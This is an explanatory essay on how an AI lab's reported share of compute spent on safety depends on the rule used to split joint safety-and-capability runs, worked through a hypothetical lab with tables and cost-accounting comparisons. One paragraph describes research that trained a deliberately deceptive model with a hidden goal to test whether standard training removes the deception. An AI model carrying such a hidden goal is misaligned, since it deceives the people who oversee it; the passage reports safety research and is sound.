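# How an AI lab's reported safety share of compute depends on the rule used to split shared runs

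## What does it mean to say that a share of a lab's compute goes to safety?

AI labs, the companies that train large AI models such as those behind chatbots, sometimes publish the percentage of their compute (the work done by AI chips) that goes to safety. This percentage is meant to show outsiders how a lab divides its effort between making models more able and keeping them from doing harm. But at an invented lab, two honest accountants who start from the same chip logs can report 6% and 44%. They agree about which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long, but disagree about how much of a job to count as safety when it served both purposes. Someone has to decide that share, because the logs don't determine it.

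How shared runs are split matters more now that people want to use these percentages to track and limit AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names the allocation of compute as one of three measurements that would help the public follow what happens inside labs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, goes further and proposes regular reports, verified by outside auditors, on how much compute a company uses for AI research and development, safety research and serving customers. He sees the reports as a step towards deliberately slowing AI development, and mentions a 10% cap on compute for AI research and development as one measure. Under such a cap, a lab could be within the limit or well over it depending on how a single large shared job was classified.

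### What the chips are doing

The usual unit of compute is the chip-hour, one chip working for one hour. Labs own chips of different makes and speeds, so an hour on one chip can produce more work than an hour on another. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job in hours of GPU time (a GPU is the most common type of AI chip) and then convert the total into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent hour, which is one hour of an Nvidia H100 chip or the same amount of work on other chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by You for the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. One percentage point of that spending is roughly $100 million a quarter.

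A run is a training job, an evaluation campaign or a group of experiments that the lab records as one item. The biggest single runs are usually pretraining runs. The model's parameters start as random numbers, and the chips adjust them repeatedly so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is not much use as an assistant. Post-training trains it further on narrower material, such as examples of good answers, programming tasks that a computer can check, and judgments from people or other models about which of two replies is better. In an evaluation run, the lab gives the model questions or tasks and scores the results, without changing the model. Research runs are experiments, often much smaller, in which staff try out a new training method or a new mix of data, or study how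 a model works inside.

All of this is development compute, which is used to build, test and study models. Labs also use chips to answer customers' requests, and whether to include those chips in the total is a separate question.

### Why one run can be both safety and capability

Capability work makes a model able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources. Safety work lowers the risk that a model causes harm through misuse or unintended behavior. Some runs serve only one of these purposes.

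Direct compute is compute from a run that serves only safety or only capability. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a clear example in 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a deliberately deceptive version of the company's model Claude. The model would have a public goal, to be helpful, and a hidden one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. Because nobody would sell such a model, the chip-hours that go into making it deceptive are direct compute for safety.

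In post-training, safety compute can't be cleanly separated from capability compute. Take a run that teaches a model both to solve programming tasks and to refuse harmful requests. The chips generate the model's answers to a mixed batch of prompts. A scoring program marks the code by whether it works and the replies to harmful requests by whether the model declined. The chips then use all the scores together to adjust one set of parameters. This joint run produces one model that is more skilled and safer than before, and it appears as one entry in the lab's log. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that Hubinger's team wanted to test against, trains a model on a stand-in for human preferences. Vox counts it among the standard techniques that both improve AI and make it safer.

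People disagree about how far the overlap extends. Vox also reports that Anthropic believes leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as doing theory. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to count part of a pretraining run as safety, since safety researchers need the resulting model. A sceptic can answer that the lab would have trained the same model anyway to sell it, and that the researchers are using something that already exists. If everything safety researchers need counted as safety, almost all of a lab's work would qualify, and the label would no longer separate safety work from other work. That does not mean that no pretraining should count. Evaluations raise a smaller version of the same problem, because when a lab tests whether a model can break into computer systems, the safety staff learn about a danger and the capability staff learn how good their model has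 become.

The overlap between safety and capability work affects a lab's planning as well as its accounting. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a lab that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Under the constant-share rules that Gan tests, a lab loses little by committing to a safety share before it knows how well safety research will work, unless the safety work also advances capability. Joint runs, which are common in practice, fall under this exception.

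### Three choices behind one percentage

Anyone who states a safety share has chosen, knowingly or not, what counts as safety work, how to split the shared runs, and what to include in the total.

Safety work can be defined by topic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), for example, Anthropic's figures include work such as alignment (getting models to do what people intend), interpretability (finding out how a model works inside) and evaluation tests. Gan instead defines safety research by effect, as whatever builds knowledge that reduces later hazard. The two definitions will often cover the same runs, but an alignment method that also makes a model much better at following instructions is safety by topic and at least partly capability by effect.

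The same problem arises when people count staff. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an estimate by the firm Glass.ai of 373 full-time safety staff at four large labs with a combined total of more than 11,000 employees, or roughly 3%. Glass.ai counted broadly, including bug-bounty participants and temporary fellows. Anthropic still objected that the figure of 119 for its own safety staff was far too low, since safety there was "not siloed into one function".

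The rule for splitting joint runs is the allocation key. Dean and Larsen choose a strict key, which counts any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also helps safety. They concede that they cannot define such work precisely and that there are many edge cases. A strict key suits their purpose of verifying a slowdown, because a generous one would let a company continue capability research under a safety label. Anthropic leaned the same way in its own published figure. It counted compute as capability when that compute advanced safety and capability equally, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

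The reporting boundary sets which compute counts towards the total, and over which period. It is easy to overlook because a percentage alone doesn't show what it is a percentage of. For example, Soni gives the share as 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, rising to 12% for research that AI carried out itself, while Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives it as between 6% and 12% of the company's "computing resources". The period matters too. The safety share will be lower in a week when a large pretraining run fills the data centres than in the week after it ends, even if the safety teams do the same work in both.

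An example disclosure from Dean and Larsen shows that the safety share depends on what counts as safety and which total it is measured against, even when the rule for splitting shared runs stays the same. In the example, 64% of all compute goes to capabilities research and development, 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer traffic that later feeds into training, 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse, and 4% to research and development with minimal effects on capabilities, while 7% sits idle. If we assume for simplicity that all of the research and development with minimal effects on capabilities is safety research, the safety share is 4% of all compute. Counting the misuse classifiers as safety too doubles it to 8%. Leaving them out and measuring against research and development compute alone gives 4 out of 68, or 5.9%.

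### The share as a formula

The three choices fit into one line:

**share = (S + Σ wᵢ × Jᵢ) / T**

S is direct safety compute. Jᵢ is the size of joint run i, and its weight wᵢ is the fraction of that run, from 0 to 1, that the key counts as safety. Σ means adding up the products wᵢJᵢ for all the joint runs. T is all the compute inside the reporting boundary. The definition of safety work determines which runs count toward S, which are among the Jᵢ, and which are in neither. The key sets the weights, and the boundary determines both T and which runs can be counted.

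Suppose a lab spends 10 units of compute on direct safety work, 40 on direct capability work and 50 on a single joint run, for a total of 100. With a weight of 0.5 for the joint run, the safety share is (10 + 0.5 × 50) / 100, or 35%. In the last column of the table, the lab also counts 100 units spent on serving customers, so T is 200.

| Weight of the joint run | Compute counted as safety | Share if T = 100 | Share if T = 200 |
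|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 35 | 35% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 60 | 60% | 30% |

The gap between the lowest and highest shares equals the size of the joint run divided by the total, which is 50 percentage points here. It doesn't depend on the amount of direct safety work. Each 0.1 increase in the weight adds five points to the share. To go from 10% to 35% without changing the weight, this lab would have to raise its direct safety compute from 10 units to 35, taking the extra 25 from other uses.

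### What makes a key defensible

Cost accountants have long dealt with shared costs. *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985) sets out a framework for weighing the pros and cons of rival methods, and its cases include the charges for reservoirs that serve several purposes. A single dam can store water for farms and also drive turbines, much as a single run can serve both safety and other goals.

Accountants have settled on an order of preference for assigning costs. FASAB's *SFFAS 4* (2017), a standard for the accounts of US federal agencies, puts direct tracing first, which means charging a cost to the thing it was for, where that is feasible and worth the expense. Assignment by cause and effect comes second, and allocation on "a reasonable and consistent basis" comes third. In a lab, direct tracing works for S and for direct capability work but not for joint runs, so the key is used to split those.

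A key can split a shared run by cause, based on which purpose made the lab spend the chip-hours, or by benefit. The US government applies the benefit test to its contractors. Under *Determining allocability* (2002), in the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor can charge part of a cost to a government contract if the cost benefits both the contract and other work, and if the split is in reasonable proportion to the benefits. A related standard, reproduced in GovCWiki's *CAS 418*, accepts a "beneficial or causal relationship".

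Causes and benefits are often hard to observe, so accountants substitute a measure of use. *Part 9904*, the US Cost Accounting Standards for government contractors, gives the example of a contractor that spreads its planning costs over all its contracts in proportion to direct labour, then bids for a contract that needs far more planning than the others. The contractor may switch to a better measure, such as the number of planning documents it processes. A lab's equivalent might be the amount of safety text and capability text in a post-training run.

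Dummies' *How to justify cost allocation decisions in cost accounting* adds two weaker grounds to cause and benefit: fairness to the other party and the recipient's ability to bear the cost. Management And Accounting Web, an online textbook, remarks that a search for a fair method often ends in ability to bear. That may be tolerable for sharing out a bill, but it is close to useless as a basis for a safety share. A joint run would be assigned to wherever the budget had room, so the percentage would reflect the budget rather than the work.

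*Part 9904* separately requires consistency. A contractor has to allocate each type of cost only once and on only one basis, with the same criteria for all similar purposes. The contractor with the planning costs may change its measure, but it has to use the new one for every contract and amend the statement that discloses its practices. Applied to compute, the rule against allocating a cost twice would stop the lab with 100 units from telling regulators that 60% of its compute was safety and telling investors that 90% was capability. Each figure would be correct on its own key, but together they would account for 150 units. A lab could also mislead readers by changing its weight between reports. Moving the weight from 0.5 to 1 would raise the reported safety share from 35% to 60% with no change in what the chips did.

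No law requires a lab to follow these contracting rules when it calculates its safety share. A contractor gains by charging more costs to the government, while a lab may gain by counting more compute as safety, either to improve its reputation or to stay under a cap. The criteria also allow more than one key. Suppose that a tenth of the text in the 50-unit run consists of harmful requests and refusals. Splitting the run by measured use gives a weight of 0.1 and a safety share of 15%. An accountant who splits it by benefit might argue that safety and capability got equal value from the run, because the lab could not have released the model without the refusals. That gives a weight of 0.5 and a share of 35%. Both methods satisfy the rules if they are applied consistently to every run.

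## What does the example lab run in one quarter, and how realistic is it?

The example lab is hypothetical, and every number in its accounts is an assumption. In one quarter of 2,190 hours, its development chips do 1,000 units of work, where a unit is 1 million H100-equivalent hours. About 457,000 H100s running continuously would do the same amount. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) prices an H100-hour at $2 in calculating the cost of training an open language model at the Allen Institute for AI. At that price, one unit costs $2 million and the quarter costs $2 billion.

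| Run | Type | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Joint | 300 |
| Post-training | Joint | 200 |
| Dual-purpose research | Joint | 60 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Direct safety | 20 |
| Alignment and interpretability research | Direct safety | 40 |
| Capability evaluation | Direct capability | 30 |
| Capability research | Direct capability | 350 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** |

In the formula, S is 60 and T is 1,000. The joint runs total 560, and direct capability compute is 380.

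Dual-purpose research means experiments whose results both safety and capability staff use. Some concern reward models, which learn to predict which of two replies people would prefer and then score replies during post-training. Others concern oversight methods, which help people check a model's work when it is too long or too technical to check unaided. The example counts dangerous-capability evaluations, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, as direct safety. This ignores what capability staff learn from them, but it keeps the number of joint runs to three.

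The table leaves out compute used to serve customers because the report counts only development compute. Direct safety runs make up 6% of the total, which is close to the only weekly figure a lab has published. According to Soni, Anthropic took that figure from a sample week in July. Nothing else in the portfolio is modeled on Anthropic.

### What the keys need to know

A key that splits joint runs must use some fact about each run. The table lists the facts for all the keys, with costs in the same units as before.

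| Input | Pretraining | Post-training | Dual-purpose research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of training examples | 1% | 15% | 50% |
| Safety share of tokens processed | 1% | 4% | 50% |
| Incremental cost of safety | 3 | 20 | 15 |
| Stand-alone cost of safety | 240 | 90 | 50 |
| Stand-alone cost of capability | 297 | 180 | 45 |

There is one more input, which applies to the lab as a whole: 100 of its 500 researchers work on safety.

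A training example is one item of material, such as a document or a prompt with its reply. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the chips' work depends much more on the number of tokens than on the number of examples. In post-training, safety's share of the examples differs from its share of the tokens because safety examples can be numerous but short. A harmful request and a polite refusal might take 200 tokens, while a worked solution to a hard maths problem can take many thousands. If safety examples make up 15% of the total but hold only 4% of the tokens, they are on average about a quarter as long as the others.

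The example lab chooses 1% of its pretraining documents for safety, for instance texts about how an AI system should behave. These documents are of average length, so they also make up 1% of the tokens. Dual-purpose research has no obvious examples to count, and its 50% safety share means that the experiments serve both purposes equally.

The incremental compute for safety is what the lab would save if it dropped the safety purpose and kept the capability one. In pretraining it is 3 units, because safety text makes up 1% of the run. In post-training it is 20 units. Safety tokens account for 8 of these (4% of the 200-unit total), and the other 12 are for repeat runs, which the lab needs when training on refusals makes the model turn down harmless requests or lose some other skill. In dual-purpose research it is 15 of the 60 units, since a lab with no interest in safety would still want most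 of the work on reward models.

The stand-alone compute for capability is the run's total minus the saving, which is 300 − 3 = 297 for pretraining. This requires no new assumption.

The stand-alone cost of safety is the compute the lab would use on a run if it had no interest in capability for its own sake. The 240 units for pretraining assume that safety researchers would still want a large model to study but could manage with one that took slightly less compute to train. The 90 for post-training would produce a model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests but isn't especially good at programming. The figure for dual-purpose research is 50, because most of the experiments would go ahead anyway.

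In every joint run, the stand-alone costs for safety and capability add up to more than the cost of the run. Separate pretraining runs would take 537 units, against 300 for the shared one. The saving of 237 units is the reason to share the run, and a key based on costs has to divide that saving between safety and capability.

### Size and shape

The lab's size is plausible. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

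| Developer | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

The estimates are rough and include chips that serve customers. For OpenAI, the 90% range is about 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving customers, with a higher share for research and training in 2024. If the example lab also split its chips evenly, its 457,000 development chips would imply a fleet of about 914,000, which is between the sizes of SpaceXAI's and Meta's fleets.

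The even split does not hold at every lab. Most of Anthropic's compute expenses in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Fleets also grow fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI had only around 400,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2024, so the example lab would have looked very large then and will look small before long. Its size does not affect the safety share, though, because doubling every row of the portfolio would leave all the percentages unchanged.

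The proportions between the rows do affect it, and the evidence on them is less favourable to the example. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate how much of a company's research and development compute goes into the final runs that produce its released models, pretraining and post-training combined. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from documents both companies filed before going public, and estimated the cost of the final runs from the computation each model needed, the price of a chip-hour and how efficiently the chips ran. The final runs came to 22.6% of spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%. The rest went on things like experiments at various scales, synthetic training data and models the companies never released.

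These estimates cover only three companies, and the error bars are wide. A single video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's figure for final runs. Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending, not the number of calculations performed, and that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. This matters little here because an H100-equivalent hour is based on a chip's theoretical performance. An hour in which the chip sits half idle still counts as a full hour, and the lab still pays for it.

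In the example, pretraining and post-training together take 50% of the compute. If those rows contained only final runs, the lab's share of compute spent on final runs would be more than twice MiniMax's and about five times OpenAI's. So the rows must include everything the lab does to produce its next model, including trial runs, failed runs and synthetic data. Experiments that aren't for a particular model go under capability research.

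I think there is a good case for counting post-training trials as joint, because a small trial of a mix of programming tasks and refusals has the same two purposes as the full run. The case is weaker for pretraining, where many trials only test whether a design learns faster.

If the lab counted only final runs and dual-purpose research as joint, and final runs took up the shares of compute that Denain and Wu found, joint compute would fall from 560 units to between 156 and 286. The gap between the lowest and highest possible safety shares would shrink from 56 percentage points to between 16 and 29.

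Better data may become available when larger labs go public, which is when Denain and Wu hope to repeat the exercise. Anthropic has filed for a listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

The 300-to-200 ratio of pretraining to post-training is a guess. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days pretraining their 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 days on post-training, so the example lab gives post-training a much larger share than they did. The example's total of 50 units for evaluation is reasonable. Ettinger and colleagues used 10 to 20% of their compute for evaluation while developing their post-training recipe on a smaller model, and the same fraction of the example's post-training row would be 20 to 40 units. The split of the 50 units between evaluating dangerous capabilities and ordinary ones is also a guess.

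### Safety data in published recipes

The 15% share of post-training examples is better supported than most of the other inputs, because a few developers publish their training data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists every set of prompts in a recipe that the Allen Institute applied to Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Ettinger and colleagues do the same for Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Both recipes start with good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then use pairs of better and worse replies (preference tuning) and finally scored tasks (reinforcement learning).

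| Recipe and stage | Safety prompts | All prompts | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning | 110,983 | 939,344 | 11.8% |
| Tülu 3, preference tuning | 63,695 | 425,145 | 15.0% |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, supervised fine-tuning | 86,224 | 2,253,916 | 3.8% |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference tuning | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Olmo 3 Think, reinforcement learning | No safety category | 104,869 | – |

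The example's 15% is therefore at the top of the published range, and the newer recipe is well below it. Ettinger and colleagues reused safety prompts from Tülu 3 but added a lot of maths and programming data, so the safety share fell mainly because the rest of the data grew. A commercial lab with millions of users may well train more on refusals than a research institute does, but we can't tell from these recipes.

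Neither recipe breaks its tokens down by category, so the 4% has only indirect support. The totals in *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later model from the same family, show that its fine-tuning data for reasoning has about ten times as many tokens per example as its data for direct answers. If the safety examples were all direct answers and the rest all reasoning, the safety share of tokens would be even lower than the example assumes. But Ettinger and colleagues had another model write out reasoning for their safety prompts as well, so their refusals are longer than a single line.

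Reinforcement learning lowers the share further. After the first release, Ettinger and colleagues continued that stage for 21 days on 224 chips, or about 113,000 chip-hours. The four main fine-tuning runs, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, took about 37,000 in total. Reinforcement learning, which had no safety category, therefore used about three times as much compute as fine-tuning, where safety made up 3.8% of the prompts. Judging by this recipe, 4% of tokens looks high for post-training as a whole.

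Prompt counts are also a poor guide to how safe the model becomes. The Olmo model's score on safety tests rose from 65.3 after preference tuning to 68.8 after the first round of reinforcement learning and 83.6 after the extended one. Safety was not one of the training categories, though some safety prompts may have come in with the general chat data, part of which Ettinger and colleagues took from Tülu 3. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's score fell from 94.4 after fine-tuning to 89.0 after preference tuning, although safety prompts made up a larger share of the second stage.

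There is no comparable figure for pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues describe their pretraining text by source, such as web pages, academic papers and code, so their description doesn't show what share is for safety. The 1% is pure assumption, as is the 50% for dual-purpose research.

Glass.ai estimates that safety staff make up roughly 3% of all employees, including sales and legal teams, at four labs. The example's 20% is a share of researchers only, so the two figures can't be compared without knowing how many of those employees do research.

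### Costs of runs that never took place

Incremental cost depends on how much compute the same run would have used without its safety purpose. Developers can partly estimate this by leaving the safety data out of a small trial. Lambert and colleagues found that their safety data was "generally orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that it had little effect on other skills. If so, a lab could drop the safety data, save the compute and keep the same capabilities. The example calculates incremental cost on this basis.

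In a trial by Ettinger and colleagues, however, safety data improved results on tests that don't measure safety. They started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one category at a time. Adding safety data raised the average score on nine such tests from 39.2 to 40.9. Most of the gain came from a test of open-ended chat, where the score rose from 19.0 to 33.0. Ordinary chat data raised that score even more, so the model may just have needed practice at conversation. Still, a lab that dropped its safety data might have to replace it with other data, and the saving would then be smaller than the compute the safety data had used. Neither trial supports the figure of 12 units for repeat runs, and no other evidence does either.

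The stand-alone cost of safety is the least supported input. An ablation can show what happens when safety data is missing, but no small trial shows what a lab would build if it cared only about safety. The figure depends on the kind of safety work. Someone who wants to study how deception arises in language models could download Olmo 3 with its training data and intermediate versions, and would need no pretraining run, so the figure should be close to zero instead of 240 units. Someone who wants to know whether the lab's newest model is dangerous needs that model, and would put the figure near 300. The example's 240 mostly reflects the second case. To replace it with a measurement, a lab would have to train a frontier model that it never meant to sell and publish how much compute it used.

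## What share results when each run is counted whole, on one side or the other?

The simplest way to handle a joint run is to count all of it as safety or none of it. Under this whole-run key, each joint run has a weight of 1 or 0, so a lab only has to classify each run, not estimate a fraction. Three joint runs can be classified in eight ways, and the table shows four that each follow from a rule a lab could state in one sentence.

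| Key | Pretraining (300) | Post-training (200) | Dual-purpose research (60) | Units counted as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 6.0% |
| Owning team | 0 | 0 | 1 | 120 | 12.0% |
| Explicit safety objective | 0 | 1 | 1 | 320 | 32.0% |
| Any safety purpose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 620 | 62.0% |

All four counts include the 60 units of direct safety compute. Each row after the first counts one more joint run entirely as safety compute, which raises the share by that run's percentage of the total: 6 points for the dual-purpose research, 20 for post-training and 30 for pretraining.

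### Counting only direct safety runs

If every joint run counts as 0% safety, only the dangerous-capability evaluations and the alignment and interpretability research count toward the safety share, which is (20 + 40) / 1,000 = 6.0%.

With this key, an outsider doesn't have to trust the lab about its motives, because the lab doesn't claim post-training as safety work. The resulting 6.0% is also the lowest the share can be, whatever fraction of the joint runs a reader considers safety, provided the direct runs are what the lab says they are.

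But zero is almost certainly the wrong weight for a run in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests. A zero weight also puts a lab that integrates its safety work at a disadvantage. Suppose a lab teaches refusals in a separate run of 20 units, then finds that this training works better as part of the main post-training run. The separate run was direct safety compute and the combined run is joint, so the lab's safety count drops by 20 units even though its model has become safer. A low percentage also doesn't show a lack of effort, since safety research usually needs less compute than training a huge frontier model, a caveat that Infobae attributes to Anthropic.

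### Definitions written to limit capability work

The closest published relatives of the direct-only key come from people who want to slow AI development, and what they define is capability work.

Dean and Larsen's strict key counts compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities. Their central cases are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the company's own use of its models for any of these. In the example lab, this key adds all three joint runs to the 380 units of direct capability compute, for a total of 940 units, or 94.0%. The remaining 60 units, or 6.0%, count as safety.

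Whether the result matches the direct-only key depends on how literally one reads "any". Safety data can improve a model's other skills, as it did in the Olmo 3 trial, and capability staff can learn from dangerous-capability evaluations. If every direct safety run had some small benefit like these, a literal reader would move all 60 units to the capabilities side and report 0%. Dean and Larsen don't seem to intend this, since their category for the remaining research allows "minimal capabilities externalities", meaning small side benefits. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use that compute for work with large effects on capabilities. This looser reading gives 6.0%.

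Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, give conditions for such a definition. Restricting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies redescribe their work. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on which activities it covers, even where they disagree about how useful an activity is for capabilities. They point out that a very simple rule, calling everything an AI company does a capabilities activity, meets all of these conditions. Under that rule, the example lab's safety share is 0%.

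They propose a more complicated classification so that companies can use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and so that outsiders can be given access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. The classification therefore has exceptions for "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", though they would consider dropping either one if it made the definition too hard to apply. If the safety exception covered exactly the example's direct safety runs, the share would again be 6.0%.

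Under the exception for product development, work on a product can fall outside capabilities without being safety, so subtracting the capabilities share from 100% may overstate the safety share. The example lab has no product row, and there subtraction gives the same figure as the safety share.

Both proposals count all doubtful compute as capabilities. Their agreement is weaker support for this rule than it looks, because Westover and Sheffield thank Larsen for comments on their draft. The rule still makes sense for limiting capability work, because a limit can tolerate a count that is somewhat too high but is defeated by one that is too low. Westover and Sheffield would much rather class harmless work as capabilities than let through work that speeds up AI, and they say their definition is not a perfect metric of what improves capabilities. The rule therefore gives a low estimate of the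 safety share.

The same error is also much larger in proportion to safety than to capability. Suppose the right weight for every joint run in the example were 0.05. Safety would then be 60 + 28 = 88 units and capability 912. A strict rule that counts 940 units as capability and the remaining 60 as safety would overstate capability by about 3% and understate safety by about 32%.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. Ignoring them makes little difference to a limit on capability, but it can noticeably change a safety share. Moving a 10-unit project from capability to safety lowers the capability count by about 1%, from 940 to 930, but raises the safety count by about 17%, from 60 to 70.

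A low estimate can still show change if the rule stays the same. Dean and Larsen want companies to shift compute from capabilities research towards customers and safety research. In their second set of shares, which illustrates this shift, capabilities research falls from 64% of all compute to 19%, and research with minimal effects on capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. Both the 4% and the 11% may understate safety work, but a reader can still see that the company has moved a lot of compute. The comparison would fail if the company had also started running its safety work separately from its other training, because compute previously used in joint runs would then be counted as new safety work.

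### Counting by team

Under the owning-team key, a joint run counts as safety if the safety team runs it. If the example lab's safety team runs the dual-purpose research and other teams run pretraining and post-training, the safety share is (60 + 60) / 1,000 = 12.0%.

A lab can apply this key from its records. The log that Dean and Larsen propose already has a field for the owner of each research job, so two clerks with the same log and organisation chart would get the same answer. Ownership is also some evidence of purpose. A safety team with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between projects, and if it spends 60 units on reward models and oversight methods, it presumably thinks they do more for safety than the alternatives. Its judgment is better informed than an outside auditor's would be.

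Under this key, a reorganisation can change the reported share even when the lab's runs stay the same. If the lab moves its reward-model researchers and all their experiments into the post-training department, the safety team loses that part of the 60 units, and if the oversight researchers follow, the share returns to 6.0%. If the head of safety takes over post-training instead, the share rises to (60 + 60 + 200) / 1,000 = 32.0%. Two labs with identical runs could therefore report 6.0% and 32.0%. The key works worst for a lab that spreads its safety staff across many teams, as Anthropic says it does.

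Ownership also doesn't reflect who uses the results. The example's reward models also help improve the model at ordinary tasks, but none of this counts as capability under the owning-team key.

### Counting by objective

Under the explicit-safety-objective key, a joint run counts entirely as safety if the lab has given it a target for safe behavior. Post-training qualifies because the lab scores replies to harmful requests by whether the model declined. The dual-purpose research qualifies because half of its purpose is safety. The safety share is (60 + 200 + 60) / 1,000 = 32.0%.

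This key has the advantage of depending on what is in the run, not on whose budget paid for the chips. An auditor can look for the refusal prompts and the scoring rule in the code and data. The key also counts work that the first two keys miss. Much of what a customer would call the model's safety, such as whether it helps with a dangerous request, comes from post-training, so a share that leaves out that run is no guide to the product's safety.

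A safety target can be a tiny part of a run and still make the whole run count as safety. Safety tokens account for only 8 of the 200 units of post-training, but the key counts all 200 as safety. The lab could halve its safety data and still report 32.0%. If it then deleted the other half, the share would drop to 12.0%.

People can also disagree about what counts as a safety objective. The 32.0% share assumes that choosing 1% of pretraining documents for safety doesn't give the run a safety objective, because the model has the same target for every document. Someone else could reasonably say that it does, because the choice is a deliberate safety measure that the lab wrote into the run. Pretraining would then count too, which would raise the share by 30 points to 62.0%.

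Every whole-run key also depends to some degree on where one run ends and the next begins. The example records post-training as a single run. In the Olmo 3 recipe, fine-tuning contained safety prompts but reinforcement learning had no safety category, and fine-tuning used about a quarter of the two stages' combined compute. If the example lab's post-training had the same proportions and the lab logged the two stages separately, only about 50 of the 200 units would count as safety. The share would be (60 + 50 + 60) / 1,000 = 17.0%, compared with 32.0% when the same work is logged as one run.

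Finer records help when safety and capability work happen in different stages, but not when one batch serves both, which may be the usual case in research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a group that forecasts AI development, predicts that "most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities". The group expects regulators to find it very difficult to separate the two, partly because the company knows much more about the work than they do.

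Its preferred solution is to require a company to devote a minimum share of its compute to research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions, so that nobody has to judge the purpose of a run. An auditor would check mainly that the company had published the work. The company would have little reason to use that compute for capability research, since its competitors would get the benefits for free. This rule still counts each run whole, but publication is much easier to observe than an objective. The group acknowledges that a company may keep its best code out of its safety experiments to prevent leaks, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models.

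### Counting any safety purpose

The last key also counts pretraining as safety compute, because safety researchers study the model it produces. The safety share is then (60 + 300 + 200 + 60) / 1,000 = 62.0%.

Counting a whole pretraining run as safety has some merit, because an older or smaller model may not behave like the newest one. The run meets a real safety need if safety researchers would have had to ask for one had the lab not already planned it.

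However, the key is a poor measure of safety work, because a lab could raise its safety percentage simply by training bigger models. Suppose the example lab doubles its pretraining from 300 units to 600 and runs the same safety experiments and other work as before, so that its total rises to 1,300. The direct share of the safety researchers falls from 6.0% to 60 / 1,300 = 4.6%, but the share under the any-safety-purpose key rises from 62.0% to 920 / 1,300 = 70.8%.

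Stopping the count at 62.0% is also hard to justify, since an indirect use could bring in the 380 units of direct capability compute as well. The example avoids this only by fixing in advance which runs are direct capability. Few people would defend 62.0% as an estimate, but it is useful as an upper limit because no key can produce a higher share without changing which runs count as joint.

### Changing what counts as safety

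Reclassifying a direct run can also change a lab's safety share. Suppose that half of the example lab's alignment and interpretability research, 20 of the 40 units, turns out to help capability as well. Those 20 units move from direct safety compute to joint compute, so S falls from 60 to 40, joint compute rises from 560 to 580, and the direct-only share falls to 40 / 1,000 = 4.0%.

The key is the same as before, since every joint run still has a weight of 0. The classification of the research has changed, and evidence can support or refute that change. For instance, the lab might find that its engineers used a method from the alignment team to train the next model faster. By contrast, moving from the direct-only key to the owning-team key raises the share from 6.0% to 12.0% without anyone having learned anything new about the runs.

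The effect of reclassifying the 20 units depends on their new category. They become joint compute if they still serve safety as well as capability. If the lab decides that they served only capability, they become direct capability compute, and the safety share excludes them under every key.

| Key | Original share | 20 units become joint | 20 units become direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 6.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
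| Owning team | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Explicit safety objective | 32.0% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| Any safety purpose | 62.0% | 62.0% | 60.0% |

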